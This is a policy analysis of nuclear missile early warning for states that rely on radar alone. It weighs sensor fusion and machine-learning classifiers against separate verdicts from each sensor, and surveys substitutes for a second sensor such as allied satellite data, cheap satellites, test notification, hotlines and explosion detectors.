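The evidence is mixed. Chinese researchers have studied the causes of false alarms in infrared satellites and proposed ways to suppress them. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom themselves think China is unlikely to maintain an automated retaliation system.

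Their conclusion about dual phenomenology is plausible but uncertain, as they acknowledge. Engineers publish papers about algorithms, while rules for authorising a nuclear launch are secret, so the public literature would probably contain more about fusion than about safeguards even if China had strict ones. American interest in fusion does not prove that the United States has abandoned its dual phenomenology rule either. Saltini and colleagues note that US Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress included a section on AI in nuclear command for the first time, and that the commander called AI central to modernisation.

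#### How a fused verdict can hide a disagreement

Fusion is efficient if the program assigns the right weight to each sensor. Suppose the chance of attack in a crisis starts at one in 1,000, and the program assigns a heat signal a likelihood ratio of one million. A working radar that should have detected the missile finds nothing, and the program assigns that result a ratio of 0.1. The combined ratio is 100,000, so the program reports a 99 percent chance of attack.

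Now suppose the heat signal's true ratio is only 900, and the program overestimated it because its training data included no reflections of this kind. The correct combined ratio is then 90, and the chance of attack is 8 percent. Commanders who see only the fused figure of 99 percent cannot catch the mistake, so for this decision the country is no better off than if it had only one type of sensor.

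A fusion program would do even worse if it ignored the silent radar altogether. This has happened in seismic monitoring for the nuclear test-ban treaty. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) explains that the automatic system forms possible events from the stations that detected something and disregards those that did not. Human analysts treat missing detections as important evidence that an event is false. The article proposes building that knowledge into the automatic system, and a missile-warning program would need it too.

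#### Separate verdicts for each sensor

Richter and Tom name "dual algorithms", which assess data from each type of sensor separately, as one possible sign that China has kept dual phenomenology. In such a system, one model would receive only infrared data and another only radar data, and an attack would count as confirmed only if both detected the same missile.

Separate models for the satellites and the radar might still share a programming error, as the students' programs did. But they would be less likely to fail at the same moment, because they would receive different physical measurements. Engineers would have to train the models independently. If they used satellite reports to decide which radar echoes to label as missiles, the radar model could learn the satellites' mistakes. The models would also need separate computers and displays to avoid a common-cause failure.

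The commanders could also receive a fused estimate, which might give a better track or alert interceptors to a faint target. But Richter and Tom point out that operators under pressure might rely on a highly confident fused verdict instead of waiting for two separate ones. The procedure for confirming an attack would therefore have to require both separate verdicts, since showing them on the screen would not be enough.

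### Machine learning in the four states' warning systems

The public positions of India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran on AI in nuclear command are easier to document than the contents of their warning systems. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, records that North Korea, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against it. India, Pakistan and China abstained.

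According to the United Nations, the resolution calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that integrate AI. A vote against it is not evidence that a state has automated its warning system, because states can oppose a resolution over its wording or its effect on negotiations. Three of the nuclear powers that voted no, the United States, Britain and France, have publicly supported human control. The Assembly also passed a broader resolution on military AI, with North Korea voting against it and Iran abstaining.

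India abstained on the resolution, but its position seems close to the text. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament shares the resolution's position that human judgement must remain at the core of nuclear decisions. This principle concerns who decides, and would be compatible with a classifier that sorts radar tracks before an officer sees them.

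India's and Pakistan's combined displays and the software in Iran's Tor-M1 vehicles could all work without machine learning, so they do not prove that machine-learning verdicts play a part in missile warning. The four states could still have such software without any public evidence of it, because a classifier inside a radar's computer would not appear in a satellite photograph and a government would have little reason to announce it.

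States with thin early-warning networks may be interested in machine learning because software costs far less than a constellation of warning satellites. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states are more likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate, as Pakistan or North Korea might. But in 2019 they thought cautious government organisations were unlikely to be early users of machine learning for nuclear operations.

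The way India and Pakistan organise their nuclear command could make an undetected error more serious. Saltini and colleagues note that both countries concentrate their command centres near the political leadership and have less infrastructure than the larger powers, which raises concern about single points of failure. If one centre sent a classifier's verdict to everyone involved, several officials might appear to agree that an attack was under way when they had all relied on the same radar.

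## What could replace a missing second sensor

India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran will probably not have enough infrared warning satellites for dual coverage in the next few years, so their leaders would need another way to check a radar warning. A full substitute would have to measure a different physical effect from the radars, fail independently of them, report before leaders act, and remain believable in a crisis. Each main candidate fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

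| Candidate | Different physical effect? | Fails independently? | In time? | Believable in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another country's satellite data | Yes, heat | Mostly | Yes, over an automatic link | Depends on that country's interests |
| Cheap infrared satellites | Yes, heat | Yes, with a separate data link | Only if one is overhead | Yes, if the government controls them |
| Notice of missile tests | No, a statement by the other side | Yes | Yes, days ahead | Partly |
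| Hotline | No, a statement by the other side | Yes, while the line works | Sometimes | Only if the claim can be checked |
| Explosion detectors | Yes, light and other effects | Yes, with separate lines | Only after impact | Yes |

### Warning data from another country

The United States already shares warnings with close allies. According to Hayes, the Strategic Command manual lists the Canadian government and a British space operations centre among the recipients. Partner countries also supply some of the staff who run the satellites' main ground station. When no alerts arrive, an ally with officers at the station can find out whether nothing has been launched or the line has failed, but a country that only receives alerts may not be able to tell.

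Ukraine was in that position in October 2026. Its radars cannot see far into Russia, and Russian Iskander missiles arrive within a few minutes. PBS News' *Ukraine had no intelligence from partners about missiles headed to Kyiv* (2026) reports that American alerts had still come early enough for Ukraine to warn the public and use its air defences. This is good evidence that one country can relay satellite data to another during a very short missile flight.

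On October 13 President Volodymyr Zelensky wrote that no partner had warned Ukraine about five ballistic missiles that hit Kyiv. Arhirova and Spike (2026) reported in *Zelenskyy says Ukraine received no intelligence from partners about missiles* that more missiles struck late that day, again without a warning. On October 19, hours after Zelensky announced that the alerts were back, Kyiv got no warning of the first of two waves of Russian ballistic missiles (Katola, 2026, *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves*). The next day he confirmed that the alerts were working.

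It is still unclear why the alerts failed. White House officials blamed bad weather, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed a software malfunction (Ivanyshyn, *Zelensky confirms ballistic missile early warning systems operational after skipped alerts*, 2026). Rubio also denied that the United States had paused intelligence sharing (Euronews, *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine*, 2026). Ukrainian officials thought the United States had stopped sharing some key intelligence (Livingstone, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, 2026). They had some reason to suspect this, because President Trump was angry about Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries, and in March 2025 his government had openly suspended intelligence sharing to push Ukraine into negotiations.

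Lastovyria (2026), in *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different*, quotes the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse, who argues that missile detection, the warning system and the Starlink satellite internet service all failed at once, although such systems have perhaps a one in a million chance of failing. This argument is weaker than it sounds because warning depends on detection, so a single fault can stop both. The trouble with Starlink is more suggestive because Starlink is a separate system, but it is not conclusive. Cloud could have delayed the detection of a small missile with a short engine burn, but it explains failures on several nights less convincingly.

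If a partner sometimes fails to pass on warnings, for whatever reason, its silence is much less informative. Suppose a partner's satellites detect 90 percent of attacks, but the partner fails to pass on one warning in five. The partner would then be silent in 28 percent of attacks instead of 10 percent. In the earlier crisis example, one sensor's report raised the chance of an attack to 47 percent. Silence from this partner would lower that to 20 percent, compared with 8 percent if the partner passed on every warning.

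A regular test message would show that the line to the partner was open, but not whether the partner was withholding information. The test message should have a different format from a real warning, because the NORAD alarms of June 1980 came from a regular test message.

A partner might have good reasons to withhold a warning. If Pakistan fired a missile at India, the United States would want to keep India from retaliating at once, and might delay the news or play it down. Indian leaders would know this, so they would trust an American assurance that nothing had been launched less in a crisis than in calmer times. Pakistan would have the same problem with China, and North Korea with Russia.

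Losing a partner's data also makes a country's own radars less useful. Patriot air-defence batteries have radars, but late satellite warnings forced Ukraine to use more interceptors, according to the aviation expert Valerii Romanenko, cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* (2026).

### The joint centre that never opened

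The most ambitious plan for sharing warning data came from the United States and Russia, which agreed in June 2000 to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow (The White House, *Memorandum of Agreement*, 2000). Officers from both countries would exchange launch reports there and resolve ambiguous ones together.

The two defence ministers had first agreed to a simpler arrangement in September 1999, in which Russian officers would watch American missile-warning data at an air base in Colorado in case computers failed at the turn of the year (Kozaryn, *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*, 1999). The Moscow centre was supposed to build on its success, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000).

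The United States and Russia never built their joint missile warning center. According to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*, the American admiral James Ellis named cost-sharing and liability among the unresolved issues. An account published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also attributes the delay to liability. Liability could hold up the project because the agreement forbade construction until the two sides had settled who would pay for any damage.

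Even a working centre would have had gaps. Its first phase covered only intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and space launches, which excluded the research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. The second phase might have covered that rocket. It included other ballistic missiles that belonged to either country and rose above 500 km, and the agreement's definition of a ballistic missile did not require a weapon. But lawyers could have argued about whether a rocket launched by Norwegian and American scientists belonged to the United States.

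Officers would also have sent reports in near real time only "if possible", and without naming the sensor. This would have mattered more to a country with only radars than to Russia and the United States, which had both types of sensor. Such a country could not have told whether a report came from an infrared satellite or another radar.

Only the third and last phase covered launches by other states, and mainly when the missile was heading over American or Russian territory, so an Indian missile bound for Pakistan would normally have fallen outside it. Neither the United States nor Russia could pass the data to a third country without the other's written consent.

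The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's page also describes Russia's 2007 offer to give the United States access to radars at Gabala in Azerbaijan and Armavir in southern Russia. With adjustments, the radars could supposedly have detected launches from India and Pakistan as well as Iran, and Russia could have linked them to the Moscow centre. Gabala, the nearer radar, is about 2,400 km from Sargodha in Pakistan. A missile over Sargodha would have to be nearly 500 km up to clear the radar's horizon, more than three times as high as it would climb on an efficient path to New Delhi. The radar could have helped only with much longer flights, and it would not have given India or Pakistan a second phenomenology.

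### Cheap and commercial infrared satellites

A country's own infrared satellites would avoid the problem of a partner's motives, but cheap ones usually fly in low orbit, which leaves gaps in coverage. The fifteen satellites that SatLeo Labs plans would have a given site in view at most about 55 percent of the time if they flew at 500 km and covered the globe evenly. Orbits that stay near India's latitude would do better. The warning crew would know when no satellite was overhead and could avoid treating a lack of detections then as evidence that no missile had been launched, but an enemy could calculate the same gaps and attack during one.

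Weather satellites in geosynchronous orbit avoid the gaps in coverage and also measure heat, but a modern one typically scans the whole side of the Earth it faces only once every ten minutes. If a missile's engine burns for 95 seconds and is visible above the clouds for the last 45, the satellite has less than a one in 12 chance of recording it. Even if it does, the image may take minutes to reach anyone.

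A better option might be to put a small infrared sensor on a communications satellite already bound for geosynchronous orbit. The US Air Force tried this in 2011 on the commercial satellite SES-2, where an experimental sensor observed a large part of the Earth for more than two years. India builds and operates satellites in this orbit, so it could try the same. One sensor would cover all of Pakistan continuously, except during solar glare, and would be much more useful for confirming an attack than a few satellites in low orbit. Pakistan would probably need Chinese help, and North Korea and Iran would find it even harder.

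None of these options is quick. In *U.S. Space-Based Ballistic Missile Early Warning and Ukraine*, Hoffmann (2026) thinks that even Europe, with far more money and experience, cannot replace American satellite warning before the 2030s. Renting a service would be faster, but a foreign company may have to obey its own government in a crisis. Lastovyria reports that the United States restricted Ukraine's military use of Starlink in the same weeks that the missile alerts failed.

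### Notice of missile tests

India and Pakistan have already removed one source of false alarms. An agreement they signed in October 2005 requires each to notify the other at least three days before the start of any five-day period in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. Launch sites and flight paths must be at least 40 km from the border and the Line of Control that divides Kashmir, and planned impact points must be at least 75 km from them.

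The distance rules make the notice more useful than a simple promise. An attacker could announce a test to make a launch look innocent, but once radar showed the missile heading for the border, officers would know that the launch broke the rules. They would not know immediately, because a track takes time to develop. Notice also helps only if it reaches the people watching the screens, and in 1995 it did not prevent the Russian alarm over the Norwegian rocket.

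The agreement does not cover cruise missiles. Pakistan tested its first Babur cruise missile in August 2005, two months before the signing, without telling India in advance. The omission has become more serious as both countries have deployed more cruise missiles. The BrahMos that India fired by accident in 2022 fell outside the agreement for a second reason, because nobody had planned to launch it.

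Extending the agreement to cruise missiles would take little effort and reveal little, since both governments usually announce these tests afterwards. It would not help with false alarms from software, clouds or falling debris, because notice of a test can only explain a real missile.

### Hotlines

A telephone call can provide information that no sensor can, such as whether somebody fired a missile by mistake. But an attacker would lie. If a government that had not attacked would always deny attacking, and an attacker would deny it nine times out of ten, a denial would cut the odds of an attack by only a tenth.

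A caller's claim is more convincing if it includes details the other side can check. If India had telephoned within a minute of the 2022 accident to say that one unarmed missile was heading for a certain district and no others would follow, Pakistan could have used its radar to check most of this while the missile was still in the air. The call would not have proved that the missile was unarmed, but an attacker who made the same claim would have had to hold back the rest of the attack to remain believable.

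India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their heads of military operations since 1971. In May 2025 the two officers used it to arrange the ceasefire, some hours after the Indian strikes on Pakistan's air bases. That record suggests the hotline is more useful for ending a crisis than for explaining a missile in flight. Before an officer who has launched a missile by accident can use the hotline, he must realise the mistake, tell his superiors and get permission to admit it, all within a few minutes.

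The other two countries have weaker communication links with their adversaries. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls in April 2023. Iran and the United States have long relied on Switzerland and other intermediaries to pass messages, and a message sent that way will seldom arrive before a missile does.

### Detecting a nuclear explosion

A nuclear explosion produces physical evidence that is very hard to mistake for anything else. Its fireball flashes brightly for a few thousandths of a second, dims as the shock wave hides it, and then brightens again. The explosion also gives off a radio pulse, X-rays and radioactive debris, and may shake the ground. American satellites watch for explosions as well as launches. According to Hayes, the Strategic Command manual requires staff to assess every nuclear explosion separately, even if they have already confirmed an attack. He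 points out that these assessments can confirm the use of a nuclear weapon and help identify who used it.

Much simpler detectors can partly replace a second sensor. In the early 1960s the United States installed flash detectors around nearly 100 of its cities and bases and connected them to command posts by telegraph line. India or Pakistan could install similar detectors around its main cities and bases for a tiny fraction of the price of a warning satellite. A seismometer 600 km away could add a second kind of evidence in less than two minutes, at least if the weapon exploded near the ground.

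Explosion detectors can also be wrong. During the November 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, faulty circuits made two American flash detectors report explosions. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the southern ocean. No other sensor clearly confirmed or ruled out an explosion, and experts still disagree about whether the flash was a secret nuclear test or a fault. An explosion over a large city would leave far less doubt, but a command post that had lost its telephone lines might still have to rely on a single detector.

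A radar and a flash detector measure different physical effects. If a radar predicts that a missile will land near New Delhi at a certain minute, and a detector there registers a nuclear flash at that minute, India has dual phenomenology in the broad sense. It also knows that the warhead was nuclear. But the confirmation arrives only after the first warhead has exploded.

### Riding out the attack

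Waiting to see whether anything lands is acceptable only if the country could still retaliate afterwards. If enough weapons, crews and communications would survive, the government does not need confirmation within minutes. On this view, a poor country should spend its money on mobile launchers, submarines and spare command posts before a second type of sensor.

This argument has some historical support. Mian and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that Britain and China had no infrared warning satellites and that France was still trying to acquire them. By then, all three had been nuclear powers for at least 40 years. Britain is an imperfect example because it receives American warnings, but its forces do not depend on them. It keeps a missile submarine on patrol, and each new prime minister writes sealed instructions that the submarine's commander would open if an attack had destroyed the government.

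#### Fear of a strike on the leadership

The first missile might kill the people who would order retaliation. Launching on warning would be a poor remedy even with two types of sensor, because the flight is so short. The country could protect its ability to retaliate, without anyone having to judge a radar report, by keeping a successor somewhere else with a list of who comes next and a way to reach the crews.

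Leaders can also use an unconfirmed warning to protect themselves. If one radar shows a missile heading for the capital, the prime minister can go to a shelter while a deputy takes command elsewhere. If the warning is false, they will have lost half an hour. One type of sensor is enough for this decision, as it was for the American troops who took shelter in Iraq in 2020.

Delegation would let more people start a war by mistake. A safer rule would let a successor order nuclear retaliation only after detectors had confirmed a nuclear explosion, and never because a telephone line had gone dead. North Korea's law, with its clause on automatic retaliation, is close to the opposite. Kim Jong Un may think he needs this threat to protect his life, since retaliation by surviving forces would come too late to save him. He may also care more about deterring a conventional strike than about avoiding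 a false alarm.

Iran was still firing missiles in September 2026, after the killing of Ali Khamenei, which is some evidence that a missile force can outlast its leader. But these missiles were conventional and Iran had hundreds of them, so the example is only partly relevant to a country with a few dozen nuclear weapons.

#### Small arsenals

A small arsenal is easier to destroy. Suppose each weapon has an independent 10 percent chance of surviving a surprise attack. A country with ten weapons would have a 35 percent chance of losing all of them, while a country with 50 would have a chance of about 0.5 percent. If five weapons survived and the enemy's defences had an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each one, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one got through, so an attacker would run a considerable risk of losing a city.

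As with sensors, adding weapons helps less if a single cause can defeat them all. A spy, a broken code or a good set of satellite images could reveal every hiding place at once, and then 50 weapons might be hardly safer than ten. Countries with small arsenals therefore have to protect their weapons in several ways, for example by putting some at sea and some on road-mobile launchers.

Waiting for a nuclear explosion before retaliating would work less well in a conventional attack, because North Korea might lose its launchers one by one over several days of bombing without any nuclear explosion. But a second type of sensor would not help much either. North Korean commanders would already know that they were under attack, and would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first.

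Riding out an attack is thus a convincing answer for India, which has promised to retaliate only after an attack has happened, and a fairly good one for Pakistan as long as its mobile missiles stay hidden. It fails if leaders do not believe in it. If they are unsure whether their forces would survive, they may abandon the plan during a crisis, when it is too late to build submarines or sensors.

### The proposal to forgo early warning

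If waiting is safer than reacting, a government might be better off without early warning. In June 2004 Mian and colleagues proposed in an Indian newspaper that India and Pakistan agree not to install early-warning systems. A reader, S. Lakshminarayanan, objected that without one India would be "taken unawares". Mian and colleagues replied that a few minutes was too little time to verify a signal, and that even the advanced American Patriot system had reportedly produced many false signals in the 2003 Iraq war.

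Unlike a unilateral promise, the proposal would free each country from the fear that the other might launch on a false alarm, because neither could detect a missile in flight.

It would be very hard to put into practice, however. India needs its missile-tracking radars to guide interceptors. It also has to consider Chinese missiles, and a treaty between India and Pakistan would not bind China. Inspectors might count large radars, but they could not easily tell whether a radar's data went to an interceptor battery, a nuclear command post or both.

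A country without sensors would still have crises, rumours and accidents. In 2022 Pakistan used radar to track a single Indian missile and see that no others were coming. Without radar data, Pakistani leaders would have had to interpret an unexplained missile on their territory based only on their opinion of India. One type of sensor cannot reliably confirm an attack, but it can provide strong evidence that a large one is not under way.

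It would make more sense to limit what the two countries can do with a warning. If both stored their warheads far enough from their missiles that neither could launch a nuclear attack within ten minutes, a false alarm could not lead immediately to a launch, however many radars they had. This too would be difficult to verify, and India has reportedly begun to move in the other direction by deploying some warheads in peacetime. But it would address the danger that Mian and colleagues identified without taking away either government's ability to detect an attack.

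### Sharing warning procedures

Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states show one another how they assess warnings. He argues that the terms in the American manual are specific to Strategic Command, and that the United States shares little early-warning vocabulary with its adversaries or even its allies. Each country also adjusts its nuclear command system to its opponents' behaviour, so American safety depends partly on how well other countries' systems work.

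Shared procedures could prevent some false alarms and help resolve others, though they would not provide a second sensor. During the Cold War, NORAD treated an unexplained loss of sensors in a crisis as a possible sign of attack. An adversary who knew this would have had reason not to jam a radar for a minor purpose. If Indian and Pakistani officers used the same terms for an accident, a test and a single launch, hotline calls would be shorter and less open to misunderstanding.

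Hayes somewhat understates what already exists. The United States and Russia agreed on a basic vocabulary for reporting launches in 2000, though they never used it at the Moscow centre. The agreement for the centre defined terms such as intercontinental missile and submarine-launched missile in English and Russian. It also set out a standard report with the time and place of launch, missile type, direction, expected impact, and whether there was one launch or several.

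The case against sharing is that an enemy who knew what a crew needs to see before it reports an attack could more easily fake an attack, or keep a real one below the reporting threshold. Strategic Command blacked out its performance measures and some of its emergency procedures before releasing the manual. A country with one type of sensor has even more to hide, because a full account of its procedures would show an attacker which sensor to disable.

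Hayes describes sharing as a minimum step towards meeting an obligation under the laws of armed conflict to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war. This reads those laws broadly, since they mainly govern how countries fight. The practical case for sharing is stronger and does not depend on the legal argument. Governments could exchange definitions, report formats and the names of the officers to call, while keeping thresholds and sensor performance secret. India and Pakistan could add these exchanges to their existing agreement on missile tests without buying satellites.
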